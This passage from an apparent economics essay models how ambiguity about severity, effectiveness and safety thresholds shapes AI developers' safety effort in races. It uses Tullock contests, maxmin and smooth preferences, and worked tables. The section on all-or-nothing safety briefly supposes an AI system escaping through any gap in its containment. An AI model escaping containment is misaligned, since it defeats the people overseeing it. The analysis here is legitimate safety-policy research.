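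If g(s) = 1 - ks, this is the simple risk function from the start, with unknown severity and known effectiveness. Halving a 70% chance removes 35 percentage points and halving a 30% chance removes 15, so effort reduces risk more in the bad model. Effort also narrows the gap between the two candidates, which reduces the ambiguity.

The cost of effort is higher in the bad model too, because money is worth more after a loss and a loss is more likely there. To see which effect wins, let M be the extra value of money after a loss, u'(W - L - s) - u'(W - s). The net benefit is then

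N_i = a_i × [-g'(s)D - g(s)M] - u'(W - s).

At the expected-utility choice, the N_i average to zero. Since the last term is negative, the part in square brackets must be positive, so N_i rises with a_i. Effort is therefore worth most in the bad models, so ambiguity aversion increases effort. Alary and colleagues sketch this proof. Snow's result depends on the proportional assumption, which Courbage and colleagues don't mention in their summary of it.

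Alary and colleagues consider effort that lowers the chance of loss by the same number of percentage points in every model:

p_i(s) = g(s) + z_i,

where z_i is an unknown background risk that effort does not affect. The benefit of effort is now the same in every model, and the net benefit is

N_i = -g'(s)D - g(s)M - u'(W - s) - z_iM.

Only the last term differs between models, and it makes effort more costly where the background risk is high. A pessimist thinks the loss is more likely to happen anyway, in which case they would also be poorer by the money they spent on prevention. Ambiguity aversion therefore reduces effort.

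The result requires the decision maker to be risk-averse, because with a linear utility function M is zero and ambiguity aversion has no effect. It also requires the cost of effort to come out of the same wealth that the loss would reduce. With more than two possible outcomes, Alary and colleagues assume that only the probability of the loss is ambiguous and that people become less risk-averse as they get richer. Even then, effort falls only if the loss is bad enough, and it can rise if the loss is only slightly worse than the other outcomes.

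The person with 100 who may lose 64 illustrates both results. Either of two precautions would reduce the average chance of loss from 50% to 40%. One cuts the chance by a fifth in each model, and the other by ten percentage points. The last three columns of the table give the most the person would pay for each precaution. Courbage and colleagues note that this maximum price and the chosen level of effort respond to preferences in similar ways.

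| Precaution | Chance of loss, bad model | Chance of loss, good model | Expected utility | Smooth, λ = 1 | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | – | – | – |
| Cut by a fifth | 56% | 24% | 6.12 | 7.21 | 7.78 |
| Cut by ten points | 60% | 20% | 6.12 | 5.71 | 5.53 |

An expected-utility maximiser values the proportional cut and the ten-point cut equally. Ambiguity aversion makes the proportional cut more attractive and the ten-point cut less attractive. The maxmin person refuses the ten-point cut at a price of 6, although the expected-utility maximiser would buy it. The maxmin person would still buy the proportional cut at a price of 7, which is too high for the expected-utility maximiser.

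A precaution can narrow the range without making the maxmin person willing to pay more than the expected-utility maximiser. Suppose it lowers the bad model's chance from 70% to 59% and the good model's from 30% to 21%. The average is again 40% and the gap shrinks from 40 points to 38, but the maxmin person will pay only 6.09, slightly less than the expected-utility maximiser. The precaution helps more in the bad model, but not enough to make up for the higher cost there.

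### Paying before the danger arrives

People often pay for prevention long before they face the danger. Berger (2014), in *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention*, gives the example of someone who exercises when young to avoid a heart attack in old age. In Berger's model, the decision maker pays for effort out of first-period wealth W_1, and the loss may happen in the second period, when wealth is W_2. The expected payoff in the second period is

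V_i(s) = p_i(s)u(W_2 - L) + (1 - p_i(s))u(W_2).

The cost of effort is now the same in every model, so only the benefit depends on which model is right. If D is the utility lost in a second-period accident and V* is the certain payoff that the decision maker considers as good as the ambiguous prospect, the first-order condition is

u'(W_1 - s) = [m_1φ'(V_1)(-p_1'(s)D) + ... + m_nφ'(V_n)(-p_n'(s)D)] / φ'(V*).

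The left side is the value of the money spent today. The right side adds up the benefit of effort under each model, giving model i a weight of m_iφ'(V_i)/φ'(V*). With the exponential φ used earlier, these weights add up to 1, so ambiguity aversion only shifts weight from good models to bad ones. It has no effect if effort lowers the probability equally in all of them.

The weights add up to more than 1 if the decision maker has decreasing absolute ambiguity aversion, meaning that the ratio -φ''(x)/φ'(x), which measures how strongly φ curves, falls as the payoff x rises. A given spread between the models then bothers the decision maker less when all the payoffs are higher. Prevention raises the second-period payoff under every model, so it also makes the remaining ambiguity bother the decision maker less.

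Berger proves that decreasing absolute ambiguity aversion is enough to raise effort as long as effort does not increase ambiguity, measured by how widely the probability of loss varies across the models. The proof covers both the proportional cut and the equal cut.

Suppose the person in the example has 100 in each period and pays in the first period for the ten-point cut. An expected-utility maximiser will pay up to 7.84, and so will someone with maxmin preferences or an exponential φ. Someone with φ(x) = -x^(-9), which has decreasing absolute ambiguity aversion, will pay up to 8.10, only 3% more even though this φ is strongly curved. Ambiguity aversion can raise the payment more when the cut is proportional. Someone with maxmin preferences would pay up to 10.89 for that cut, because it lowers the chance of loss in the bad model by 14 points instead of ten.

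Timing also matters when the odds are known. Courbage and colleagues compare two results about prudent people, meaning those who save more when their future becomes riskier. When the chance of loss is about one half, a prudent person spends less on self-protection than a risk-neutral person if the spending and the loss fall in the same period, but more if the spending comes a period earlier. Prudent people want to have money when they face the risk, and spending in the same period leaves them with less. Spending earlier uses money from a period without risk.

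Whether people can move money between periods therefore matters. Li and Peter (2018), in *Should We Do More When We Know Less?*, point out that two-period models in which people also choose how much to save behave like one-period models. Their point concerns expected utility, but the same reasoning could weaken Berger's result. If a company pays for safety this year from reserves it would otherwise keep for an accident next year, it still has less money when the accident happens, so paying early changes little. Berger's model fits better when the company spends something it could not have saved, such as its engineers' time.

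### If disaster leaves nothing to spend

The one-period result of Alary and colleagues depends on money being worth more after a loss. This is true after a burglary, or after an AI accident that leaves the developer in business with large bills to pay, but not after the disasters in AI race models, where the developer's payoff is 0 however much it has spent.

Suppose a safe launch is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a precaution reduces the value of a safe launch by t. The developer has no rival, and the chance of disaster is either 70% or 30%, with equal weight. If the precaution lowers both chances by ten points, an expected-utility maximiser compares 0.5 with 0.6(1 - t) and will accept a t of up to 0.17. A developer with maxmin preferences compares 0.3 with 0.4(1 - t) and will accept up to 0.25. Ambiguity aversion therefore makes the ten-point cut more attractive to the developer, although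 it made such a cut less attractive to the householder. If the precaution instead lowers each chance by a fifth, the maxmin developer will accept a t of up to 0.32.

The reason is that the developer loses t only if it survives. The more likely disaster is, the less it expects to give up by being careful. In general, if q_i(s) is the chance of survival under model i and v(s) is the value of a safe launch, which falls as effort rises, then

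N_i = q_i'(s)v(s) + q_i(s)v'(s).

The second term is the loss from effort, and it is smaller in models where survival is less likely. So if effort raises the chance of survival by the same amount in every model, its net benefit is highest in the models where survival is least likely.

Someone who already faces a high risk of death will pay more for a given reduction in that risk, because they are less likely to need the money. Economists who study how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying call this the "dead-anyway effect". According to Courbage and colleagues, Nicolas Treich showed in 2010 that ambiguity aversion raises what people will pay for their own safety if an extra unit of wealth is worth more to them alive than dead.

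If a developer expects to get nothing after a disaster, the remaining reason for ambiguity aversion to discourage effort is doubt about whether the effort works. Competition adds another drawback because effort also affects who wins, and the equilibrium with a rival needs a separate calculation.

### Unknown severity and unknown effectiveness

Suppose the householder knows that the chance of loss is 50% without any precaution. A new kind of lock either lowers it to 30% or has no effect, and the householder gives these two possibilities equal weight. The average chance of loss with the lock is again 40%, so an expected-utility maximiser who pays in the same period will pay 6.12, as before. Someone with smooth preferences and λ = 1 will pay 4.86. Someone with maxmin preferences will pay nothing, because the lock does not work in the worst model.

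Without the lock, this person faces no ambiguity. Buying it creates a range of 30% to 50%. Alary and colleagues show that when effort widens the range in this way, the case for doing less is stronger, because the effort helps least and costs more in the bad models.

The risk function p(s) = a(1 - ks) separates the two kinds of ignorance. If the severity a is unknown, the bad models are the severe ones, where each unit of effort removes the most risk. If the effectiveness k is unknown, the bad models are those in which effort removes the least. To compare them without the complication of who pays when, suppose the developer's payoff is its chance of survival minus a cost of s²/4, which it pays in advance. Here s is again a share of resources. Another unit of effort adds ak to survival and costs s/2, so a developer that knows both numbers chooses

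s = 2ak.

The decision maker chooses 0.6 when severity is 0.6 and effectiveness is 0.5. In the table, severity and effectiveness keep these averages, but one or both can take two equally likely values, independently of each other. An expected-utility maximiser chooses 0.6 in every row. The last column shows the choice of a decision maker with maxmin preferences, who considers only the highest severity and the lowest effectiveness.

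| Unknown | Possible severities | Possible effectiveness | Maxmin effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Severity | 0.4 or 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Effectiveness | 0.6 | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Both | 0.4 or 0.8 | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Effectiveness, possibly zero | 0.6 | 0 or 1 | 0 |

When both the severity of the danger and the effectiveness of safety work are unknown, the developer plans for a severe danger that safety work can do little about. With a highest severity of 0.8, maxmin effort exceeds 0.6 only if the lowest effectiveness is above 0.375. If the set includes a model in which safety work has no effect, effort falls to zero whatever the severity, even if the developer thinks that model is unlikely.

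Smooth preferences give a less extreme answer. With λ = 5, the developer in the last row chooses an effort of about 0.33. At zero effort, the chance of survival is the same under both models, so the developer gives neither extra weight and finds some safety work worthwhile. As effort rises, the two survival chances diverge, and the developer gives more weight to the model in which safety work fails. At the chosen effort, the developer acts as if the chance that safety work is effective were 27% instead of 50%.

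Doubts about whether a precaution will work can discourage people from taking it, even if they are not ambiguity averse. In 1989 Hiebert studied self-insurance with known odds and found that greater risk aversion always increases self-insurance when the size of the loss is uncertain, but not always when the effectiveness of self-insurance is uncertain. Eric Briys, Harris Schlesinger and Matthias von der Schulenburg explained in 1991 that an unreliable precaution creates a new worst outcome, in which the precaution fails and the person bears the loss as well as the money spent trying to prevent it. A more risk-averse person may spend less on the precaution to make that outcome less bad.

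Li and Peter confirm that only the average effect of self-protection matters to an expected-utility maximiser, so ambiguity aversion causes the entire drop from 6.12 to 4.86 in the lock example.

Berger considers it implausible that effort would increase ambiguity, and regards the cases in which Alary and colleagues find that ambiguity reduces effort as unusual. This view is reasonable for exercise and heart disease, since doctors have long records of who exercised and who fell ill, but AI developers have no such records. A developer may know roughly what would happen if it did nothing but have little idea what its safety team can achieve. In that case, more safety effort increases ambiguity. Courbage and colleagues describe the empirical literature on prevention as limited, so there is little evidence about which case is more common even for ordinary risks.

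## Equilibrium safety when two developers do not know the risk function

One drawback of safety for a developer with a rival is a lower chance of winning. Whether not knowing the risk function makes the developer more careful depends on how much it would value that lost chance in the cases it fears.

A search in December 2026 found no published AI race model in which the developers are averse to ambiguity. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, comes closest. In that model, a regulator must fix how one lab divides its computing power before anyone knows how well safety research works. The regulator uses minimax regret. For each possible technology, it calculates how much worse a rule does than the best rule for that technology, and it picks the rule whose largest shortfall is smallest. The regret from committing early is small unless safety work also advances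 capability. But the model has only one lab and represents its rivals by a deadline.

The illustrative model below combines standard parts: the simplest Tullock contest, the payoffs of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the risk function p(s) = a(1 - ks), and the preferences described earlier. Its numbers are examples, not estimates of real risks.

### The model

Two developers choose their safety efforts, s_1 and s_2, at the same time. Each puts the rest of its resources, x = 1 - s, into speed. Developer 1 wins with probability

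w = x_1 / (x_1 + x_2).

As in the race of Armstrong and colleagues, the winner's safety effort determines the chance of disaster. With b again as the loser's share, developer 1's expected payoff is

w × q(s_1) + (1 - w) × b × q(s_2).

Both developers have the same information and the same attitude to ambiguity.

To find the equilibrium, first suppose that both developers know the risk function and choose s. Developer 1 then considers raising its effort by a small amount ε.

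Its chance of winning falls by ε/[4(1 - s)]. When both developers put half their resources into safety, for example, one more point of effort costs half a point of winning chance. Winning instead of losing is worth q(s) - bq(s), so the expected loss is

ε(1 - b)q(s) / [4(1 - s)].

On the other side, developer 1 wins half the time, and its system is now safer by εq'(s). The expected gain is εq'(s)/2. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

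q'(s)/q(s) = (1 - b) / [2(1 - s)].

The left side is again the proportional gain in survival. Raising the survival probability from 20% to 22% therefore motivates a developer as much as raising it from 50% to 55%, because both are increases of a tenth. The effect of ambiguity depends on how this proportional gain differs between the models a developer considers possible.

With the linear risk function and b = 0, the condition becomes

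s = 2/3 - (1 - a)/(3ak),

or zero if that number is negative. The fraction compares the chance of surviving without any safety effort, 1 - a, with the risk that full effort would remove, ak. Developers make some effort only if ak is more than half of 1 - a, and they never put more than two thirds of their resources into safety.

Two developers would do much better with a binding agreement. Speed only decides which of them wins, so if both slow down equally, each still wins half the time and the winner's system is safer. With k = 1, they could make the chance of disaster as close to zero as they liked. Anything that raises equilibrium effort in this model therefore helps both developers.

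### When severity is unknown

Suppose k = 1, b = 0, and severity is either 0.4 or 0.8. Developers that weight the two values equally and maximise expected payoff act as if severity were the average, 0.6. Their effort is 2/3 - 0.4/1.8 = 0.444.

Developers with maxmin preferences consider only the worst case. A severity of 0.8 gives the lowest payoff whatever either developer does, so they behave as if they knew severity was 0.8 and choose an effort of 0.583.

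Developers with smooth ambiguity preferences fall in between. Let φ(u) = -e^(-10u), the exponential function used earlier with λ = 10, and let the prior weights again be equal. At the equilibrium, developers act as if the chance that severity is 0.8 were 72%. With that weight, average severity is 0.69, so effort is 0.517. With λ = 5, effort would be 0.487.

The chance of disaster that actually results depends on the true severity, which neither developer knows:

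| Preferences | Effort | Disaster if severity is 0.4 | If it is 0.6 | If it is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.444 | 22% | 33% | 44% |
| Smooth, λ = 10 | 0.517 | 19% | 29% | 39% |
| Maxmin | 0.583 | 17% | 25% | 33% |

Ambiguity aversion makes the race safer in every column. Raising the hazard has a similar effect in some race models where the hazard is known. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, two firms decide over time whether to race or pause, and a higher hazard favours slowing down.

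More ambiguity does not necessarily mean more effort. In *The value of a statistical life under changes in ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Courbage and Rey (2019) studied how much people will pay to lower their own risk of dying. An ambiguity-averse person will pay more when the risk is ambiguous than when it is known, but may pay less when an ambiguous risk becomes more ambiguous.

The same reversal can occur in the race. In this example, a severity of 0.8 keeps its 50% weight, but two possibilities replace 0.4, namely 0.5 with a weight of 37.5% and 0.1 with a weight of 12.5%. The average is still 0.6, but the spread is larger. With λ = 10, effort rises slightly, from 0.517 to 0.523. With λ = 50, it falls from 0.580 to 0.578. Developers that strongly dislike ambiguity almost ignore the 0.1 case, but they give the 0.5 case more weight than they gave the 0.4 case, which leaves a little less weight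 for 0.8. The reversal is tiny here, and it cannot happen under maxmin as long as the worst severity stays the same or rises.

### When effectiveness is unknown

Suppose severity is known to be 0.5, while effectiveness is either 0.5 or 1. Developers that maximise expected payoff act on the average effectiveness of 0.75 and choose a safety effort of 0.222. Maxmin developers plan for an effectiveness of 0.5, at which the formula gives exactly zero, so they put everything into speed.

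If safety work achieves little, a developer that slows down lowers its chance of winning and hardly raises its chance of survival. Pessimism about effectiveness makes both developers worse off, because even at an effectiveness of 0.5 they would gain if both were fully careful.

With smooth preferences and λ = 10, effort falls only to 0.203. At such low effort, developers' payoffs are nearly the same whether or not safety work is effective, so they put only 56% of the weight on the model in which it is ineffective. Effort falls to zero only if developers ignore the possibility that safety work is effective.

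Real developers probably know neither severity nor effectiveness. Suppose severity is 0.4 or 0.8, effectiveness is 0.2 or 0.8, and all four combinations are equally likely. In the earlier example with these values, the maxmin effort of a developer without a rival fell from 0.60 to 0.32, but in the race, effort rises slightly, from 0.222 to 0.25.

The difference comes from how each developer measures the benefit. Full effort removes 16 points of risk in the worst combination, compared with 30 points on average. The developer without a rival paid a fixed cost in advance, so it cared about the number of points removed. A racing developer compares that number with the chance of survival. Adding 16 points to a 20% chance, as in the worst combination, is a slightly larger proportional gain than adding 30 points to a 40% chance.

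In this case, smooth preferences with λ = 10 lead to more safety effort (0.359) than maxmin does. They give extra weight to both severe models, including the one in which safety work is effective, whereas maxmin uses only the severe model in which safety work mostly fails. As λ grows, effort eventually falls back towards 0.25, so a stronger dislike of ambiguity does not always move safety effort in the same direction.

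### Background risk

Developers may also worry about dangers that their own safety effort cannot affect, such as a war or an accident at a company outside the race. Suppose such a danger strikes independently and spares everybody with an unknown probability z. Developer 1's expected payoff is then

z × [w × q(s_1) + (1 - w) × b × q(s_2)].

Both the gain from more effort and the loss from less speed shrink in proportion to z, so the best choice does not depend on z. This is true whether developers maximise expected payoff or have maxmin or smooth preferences. With a severity of 0.6 and k = 1, effort is 0.444 whether z is 0.9 or 0.5, although the total chance of disaster is 40% in the first case and 67% in the second.

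This table collects the results, all for b = 0. Possible values are equally likely, and where two quantities are unknown they are independent.

| Unknown | Possible values | Expected utility | Smooth, λ = 10 | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (k = 1) | 0.4 or 0.8 | 0.444 | 0.517 | 0.583 |
| Effectiveness (a = 0.5) | 0.5 or 1 | 0.222 | 0.203 | 0 |
| Severity and effectiveness | 0.4 or 0.8; 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.222 | 0.359 | 0.25 |
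| Background survival (a = 0.6, k = 1) | 0.5 or 0.9 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.444 |

The result for background risk changes if the danger adds to the chance of disaster instead of multiplying survival. Let p(s) = 0.6(1 - s) + z, where z is an extra risk of 0 or 20 percentage points. A given increase in effort still raises the chance of survival by the same number of points, but survival is lower when z is high, so the proportional gain is larger. Expected-utility developers choose s = 0.5 and maxmin developers choose s = 0.556. The additive version applies if the background danger can strike only when the developers' own system does not fail first. If the two dangers are independent, the multiplicative version applies.

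### Why pessimism works differently in a race

Alary and colleagues found that ambiguity aversion makes a householder spend less on prevention when the unknown part of the risk is an added background danger. The racing developers in the last example face the same kind of danger, but ambiguity aversion makes them take more precautions. The two cases differ in what the householder and the developers must give up for prevention.

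To take precautions, the householder spends money they would badly miss after a burglary. Being careful instead lowers the developer's chance of winning a prize that is worth nothing after a disaster, so the developer gives up less by being careful when a disaster is more likely.

In the example with unknown severity, expected-utility developers stop at an effort of 0.444. At that point, a small increase in effort adds 0.20 to expected payoff per unit of effort and subtracts 0.35 if severity is 0.4. If severity is 0.8, it adds 0.40 and subtracts only 0.25. The gains and losses balance when each case has a weight of one half. Any extra weight on the severe case makes more effort worthwhile, because safety work removes more risk there and the prize is less likely to be worth anything.

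The cost side of this argument is the dead-anyway effect described earlier. *The value of a statistical life under ambiguity aversion* (Treich, 2010) links this effect to ambiguity aversion. The 2008 working version adds that ambiguity aversion may also lower the marginal benefit of a person's own protective effort, so the total effect is unclear. In the race, the benefit falls by more than the cost when effectiveness is unknown.

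One formula covers all of these cases. If r_i is the proportional gain in survival under model i and R is the right side of the equilibrium condition, (1 - b)/[2(1 - s)], smooth preferences lead to

m_1φ'(V_1)q_1(r_1 - R) + ... + m_nφ'(V_n)q_n(r_n - R) = 0.

As with a single decision maker, ambiguity aversion raises effort if r_i is higher in the models with low survival and reduces effort if r_i is lower in those models. If r_i is the same in every model, as with a multiplicative background risk, ambiguity aversion has no effect.

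### A worse danger without a higher perceived risk

When k = 1, the equilibrium has a surprising property. The chance of disaster is then p = a(1 - s), and q'(s) equals a. Multiplying both sides of the equilibrium condition by 1 - s gives

p/(1 - p) = (1 - b)/2, so p = (1 - b)/(3 - b).

The formula for the equilibrium chance of disaster does not include severity. If losing is worth nothing, developers choose their safety effort so that the chance of disaster is one third, whether severity is 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. If losing is worth half as much as winning, the chance is 20%. The formula applies only when severity is above the chance it gives. When severity is lower, developers make no safety effort and the chance of disaster is a.

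One third is the chance that developers perceive. For maxmin developers, it is the chance in the severe case they plan for, and for smooth developers, it is the average under their tilted weights. If the true severity is lower than the one they act on, the actual chance is also lower, as the earlier table showed.

Polborn finds the same property in a different race, where the least careful developer determines the risk. In an example with a linear risk function, the equilibrium probability of catastrophe does not depend on the slope, because everyone chooses tighter limits when the slope is steeper.

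The property also means that outside safety research can fail to lower the chance of disaster. Suppose outside researchers find a free technique that lowers severity from 0.8 to 0.6. Developers that hear about it cut their effort from 0.583 to 0.444, and the chance of disaster stays at one third. Gan finds a weaker version of this response in the race among several labs described earlier. When every lab must put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, labs raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, the most they can. The probability of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to 53.6%.

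The offset is only partial in the illustrative model too when safety work cannot remove all of the danger. With b = 0 and positive effort, the general formula is

p = 1/3 + (2/3) × a(1 - k).

The term a(1 - k) is the risk that remains at full effort. If k is 0.5, raising severity from 0.6 to 0.8 increases effort from 0.222 to 0.5, but the chance of disaster rises from 53% to 60%.

What developers are competing for matters more than severity when k = 1. With n developers and b = 0, the chance of disaster is

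p = (n - 1)/(2n - 1),

which is 33% for two developers, 40% for three and 44% for five, and approaches 50% as more join. Each newcomer lowers a developer's chance of winning and hence the chance that its own precautions will matter. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting an industry's resources among more firms raises the risk.

Polborn's opposite result, that two competitors are the worst case, comes from assuming both that the least careful developer determines the risk for all and that developers fear a catastrophe at least as much as they want to win (b is at least one half in the present notation). A careless developer then also endangers the value it would get from a rival's safe win, and that value matters more when there are more rivals.

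Making the contest more decisive has a strong effect. With two developers and b = 0, the general Tullock formula gives p = α/(2 + α), which is 50% when α is 2 and 71% when α is 5. At α = 5, developers that act on an average severity of 0.6 make no safety effort, while maxmin developers that act on a worst-case severity of 0.8 still make a small effort of 0.107.

Raising the loser's share makes disaster less likely. Bova and colleagues analyse a windfall clause, under which developers promise to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose losing was worth nothing before, the winner gives away half its profits, and developers regard those donations as 40% as bad as a disaster. By their formula, the clause raises the loser's share, b, from 0 to 0.375. In the two-developer model, this would lower the chance of disaster from 33% to 24%, again regardless of how severe the disaster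 is.

A disaster can also be worse because it does more harm, and this does make the race safer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 - W, and a catastrophe does harm C, which can exceed the value of winning. In this model, if C is high enough, pausing is in each state's own interest.

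To put their payoffs on the scale used here, one shifts them so that disaster is worth 0 and a safe win 1. The loser's share becomes

b = 1 - W/(1 + C).

With W = 1, the equilibrium chance of disaster in the two-developer model is 1/(3 + 2C). This is 33% when C is 0, meaning a disaster is no worse than losing, 20% when C is 1 and 8% when C is 5. Maxmin developers unsure of C would plan for its highest value. Uncertainty about how bad a disaster would be therefore makes them accept less risk, while uncertainty about how likely it would be does not change the risk they perceive. The effect of C depends on the kind of race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a contest over when to deploy, in which a shared catastrophe cost cancels out of the decision.

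### How one developer's effort affects the other's

Safety efforts in this model are strategic complements, meaning that when one developer does more, the other wants to do more too. With k = 1 and b = 0, developer 1's best reply to its rival's speed x_2 is

x_1 = -x_2 + √(x_2² + x_2/a).

At a severity of 0.6, a developer chooses a safety effort of 0.367 if its rival makes none, 0.444 if its rival also chooses 0.444, and 0.589 if its rival chooses 0.8.

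A developer benefits from its own precautions only if it wins. When its rival slows down, it wins more often, so it benefits more from them. If b is positive, the rival's extra care also makes losing safer and thus less bad. Near the equilibrium, each point of effort one developer adds leads the other to add (1 + b)/4 of a point, or a quarter of a point when b is 0.

Complementarity slightly amplifies the effect of ambiguity. Suppose developers go from acting on a severity of 0.6 to acting on 0.8. If the rival's effort stayed at 0.444, a developer would raise its own to 0.554. Because each reacts to the other, both end up at 0.583. There is no equilibrium in which one developer is careful and the other reckless, because a developer's best speed always rises with its rival's. The reckless developer would have to be responding to a faster rival, but its rival is slower.

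Complementarity can be much stronger when the least careful developer determines the risk. In Polborn's model, a developer that is more careful than its rival gives up strength without making anyone safer, so it loosens its limits to match. If everyone else is as reckless as possible, the best reply is to be just as reckless. Maximum recklessness by everyone is therefore an equilibrium however severe the danger is. Fear of the worst severity cannot eliminate it and can only improve the best equilibrium. Polborn notes that developers would reach the best equilibrium if they moved one after another, since each could see what the others had done.

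With more competitors, rivals may not follow a developer that slows down. In Gan's race, labs choose only their speed, and each keeps some value after a safe race even if it does not win the commercial prize. When one of N labs slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is more than N(N - 2) times that value. Otherwise they speed up. With two labs, any prize meets this condition. With three, the prize must be more than three times that value, and with four, more than eight times.

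*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence on how people react in such races. The experiment paired 338 participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. An unsafe step moved a player forward 1.5 places instead of 1 and gave a higher immediate payoff. It also raised that player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

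People were more likely to choose an unsafe step right after their opponent had taken one, with odds about 1.9 times as high in one of the statistical models. This fits strategic complementarity, although the researchers looked for the pattern only after their planned tests had found nothing.

In one of those planned tests, players took unsafe steps about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. This counts against the two-developer model, which predicts efforts of 0.63 and 0.44 respectively. The comparison is rough because the setback in the experiment hit only the player who had taken the risk. The experiment also does not test how people respond to ambiguity, because players in each group knew the maximum risk.

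### Hostile rivals

So far, each developer has valued a rival's safe win at least as much as a disaster. Developers who hate each other so much that they would prefer a disaster have a negative b. Armstrong and colleagues mention this case but leave it out of their analysis.

A mildly negative b makes the race more dangerous but does not change the effect of ambiguity about severity. At b = -0.5 and k = 1, the perceived chance of disaster is 43%. Expected-utility developers who expect an average severity of 0.6 choose an effort of 0.286, and maxmin developers who assume a worst-case severity of 0.8 choose 0.464.

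When b falls below -1, the direction reverses, and maxmin developers can make less effort than expected-utility developers. In a symmetric equilibrium, each developer's expected payoff is (1 + b)q(s)/2, which is negative and falls as survival becomes more likely. Maxmin developers therefore plan for the lowest severity, which is the worst case for them because a rival is more likely to win and enjoy the prize. At b = -1.5, expected-utility developers make an effort of 0.074, while maxmin developers make none. Efforts also stop being complements near the equilibrium, since a more careful rival is a greater threat.

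A developer with b below -1 would choose certain disaster over a coin toss to decide which of the two developers wins safely. That is hard to imagine for a company, but somewhat easier for a government that expects to be destroyed if its enemy wins.

### When effort costs money

The model assumes that safety effort costs only speed. Suppose each developer also pays c times its effort in advance, in money that it would value even after a disaster. With k = 1 and b = 0, the symmetric equilibrium is

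s = 1 - 1/(3a - 4c).

If c is 0.05, full effort reduces a developer's payoff by 5% of the value of a safe win. Effort at the average severity of 0.6 falls from 0.444 to 0.375. Maxmin developers who fear a severity of 0.8 choose an effort of 0.545, so pessimism about severity still makes developers more careful.

The result for background risk does change. If everyone survives the outside danger with probability z, a lower z reduces the value of the prize but not the cost, so the 4c in the formula becomes 4c/z. With a severity of 0.6 and z equal to either 0.5 or 0.9, expected-utility developers choose an effort of 0.340. Maxmin developers choose 0.286, because they assume the worst about the outside danger and so take less care over the risk they can influence. As in the householder's problem, part of the cost is money that keeps its value after the loss. If the disaster also made money worthless,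 the cost would shrink along with the prize and background risk would again have no effect.

Polborn considers the opposite case, in which speed costs money. If the cost is high enough, developers have a reason to hold back even in a very decisive contest. Adding such a cost to the two-developer model also reverses the effect of background risk. With the same numbers, except that speed rather than safety costs 0.05 per unit, expected-utility developers choose a safety effort of 0.521 and maxmin developers choose 0.545. A developer that thinks it may not survive to collect the prize has more reason to save the money it would have spent on speed.

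## When safety is all or nothing and the required level is unknown

In the risk functions used so far, a little more effort always makes a system a little safer, but some protections do little until they are complete. If an AI system can escape through any gap in its containment, closing nine of ten gaps may barely reduce the danger, and closing the tenth removes it. Such cases have a safety threshold, a level of safety below which disaster is likely and above which it is not, and developers may not know what that level is.

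Rules can create a threshold even where the danger falls gradually. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines a proposed cap on each AI company's monthly chance of catastrophe. In its scenario, the most capable system's risk without protection would be about 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve the risk almost six times. That would take about 17 months if a lab gave all its computing power to safety research and the research were as productive as assumed. A second rule limits delay to at most 30 months, so the lab cannot keep both rules if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed. That productivity is unknown, so nobody knows how much safety work the cap requires.

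### The race with a threshold

Take the two-developer race from the previous section, with a loser's share of zero, and change only the risk function. The winner's system is certainly safe if its safety effort reaches the threshold T. Otherwise everyone survives with probability q0:

q(s) = 1 if s is at least T, and q(s) = q0 if s is below T.

The developers know only that the threshold T lies in a range whose top is h. A developer with maxmin preferences acts as if T were h, because raising the threshold can make a safe system dangerous but never a dangerous one safe. The developer should then either make an effort of h, which guarantees safety, or make no effort and put everything into speed, since any effort below h leaves the chance of survival at q0 in the worst case.

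Suppose both developers choose h. Each wins half the time and always survives, which gives a payoff of 1/2. If one of them drops its effort to zero, its speed is 1 against its rival's 1 - h. It wins with probability 1/(2 - h), and its system is then safe with probability q0. This deviation doesn't pay, and mutual safety is an equilibrium, if q0/(2 - h) is at most 1/2. That is the same as

q0 ≤ 1 - h/2.

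Now suppose both race, so that each gets q0/2. A developer that switches to an effort of h wins with probability (1 - h)/(2 - h) and then survives for certain. Mutual racing is an equilibrium if this is at most q0/2, or

q0 ≥ 2(1 - h)/(2 - h).

At least one of the two conditions always holds, and both hold when q0 lies between the two limits. There is no equilibrium in which one developer is safe and the other races.

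The next table uses a q0 of 0.6 and ranges centred on 0.5.

| Possible thresholds | h | Safety needs q0 of at most | Racing needs q0 of at least | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for certain | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | Safety only |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.46 | Safety or racing |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.18 | Racing only |

With this q0, safety is the only equilibrium until h reaches about 0.57, and racing is the only one once h passes 0.8.

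Pessimism about severity made developers more careful in the race with a smooth risk function, but pessimism about the threshold does so only up to a point. A developer that thinks it needs more effort to be safe at first makes that effort, choosing 0.7 instead of 0.5. Once h passes 0.8, guaranteeing survival would mean giving up too much speed, and effort drops straight from 0.8 to zero. The chance of disaster then jumps from zero to 40% unless the true threshold is zero. Both developers would still prefer mutual safety, worth 0.5 to each, to mutual racing, worth 0.3.

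In the middle case, the outcome depends on how much the developers trust each other. With h at 0.7, a developer facing a careful rival gets 0.50 by being careful and 0.46 by racing. Facing a reckless rival, it gets 0.23 by being careful and 0.30 by racing. It will be careful only if it thinks its rival is at least 64% likely to be careful too. Two developers who both want the safe outcome can end up racing because neither is confident enough that the other will be careful.

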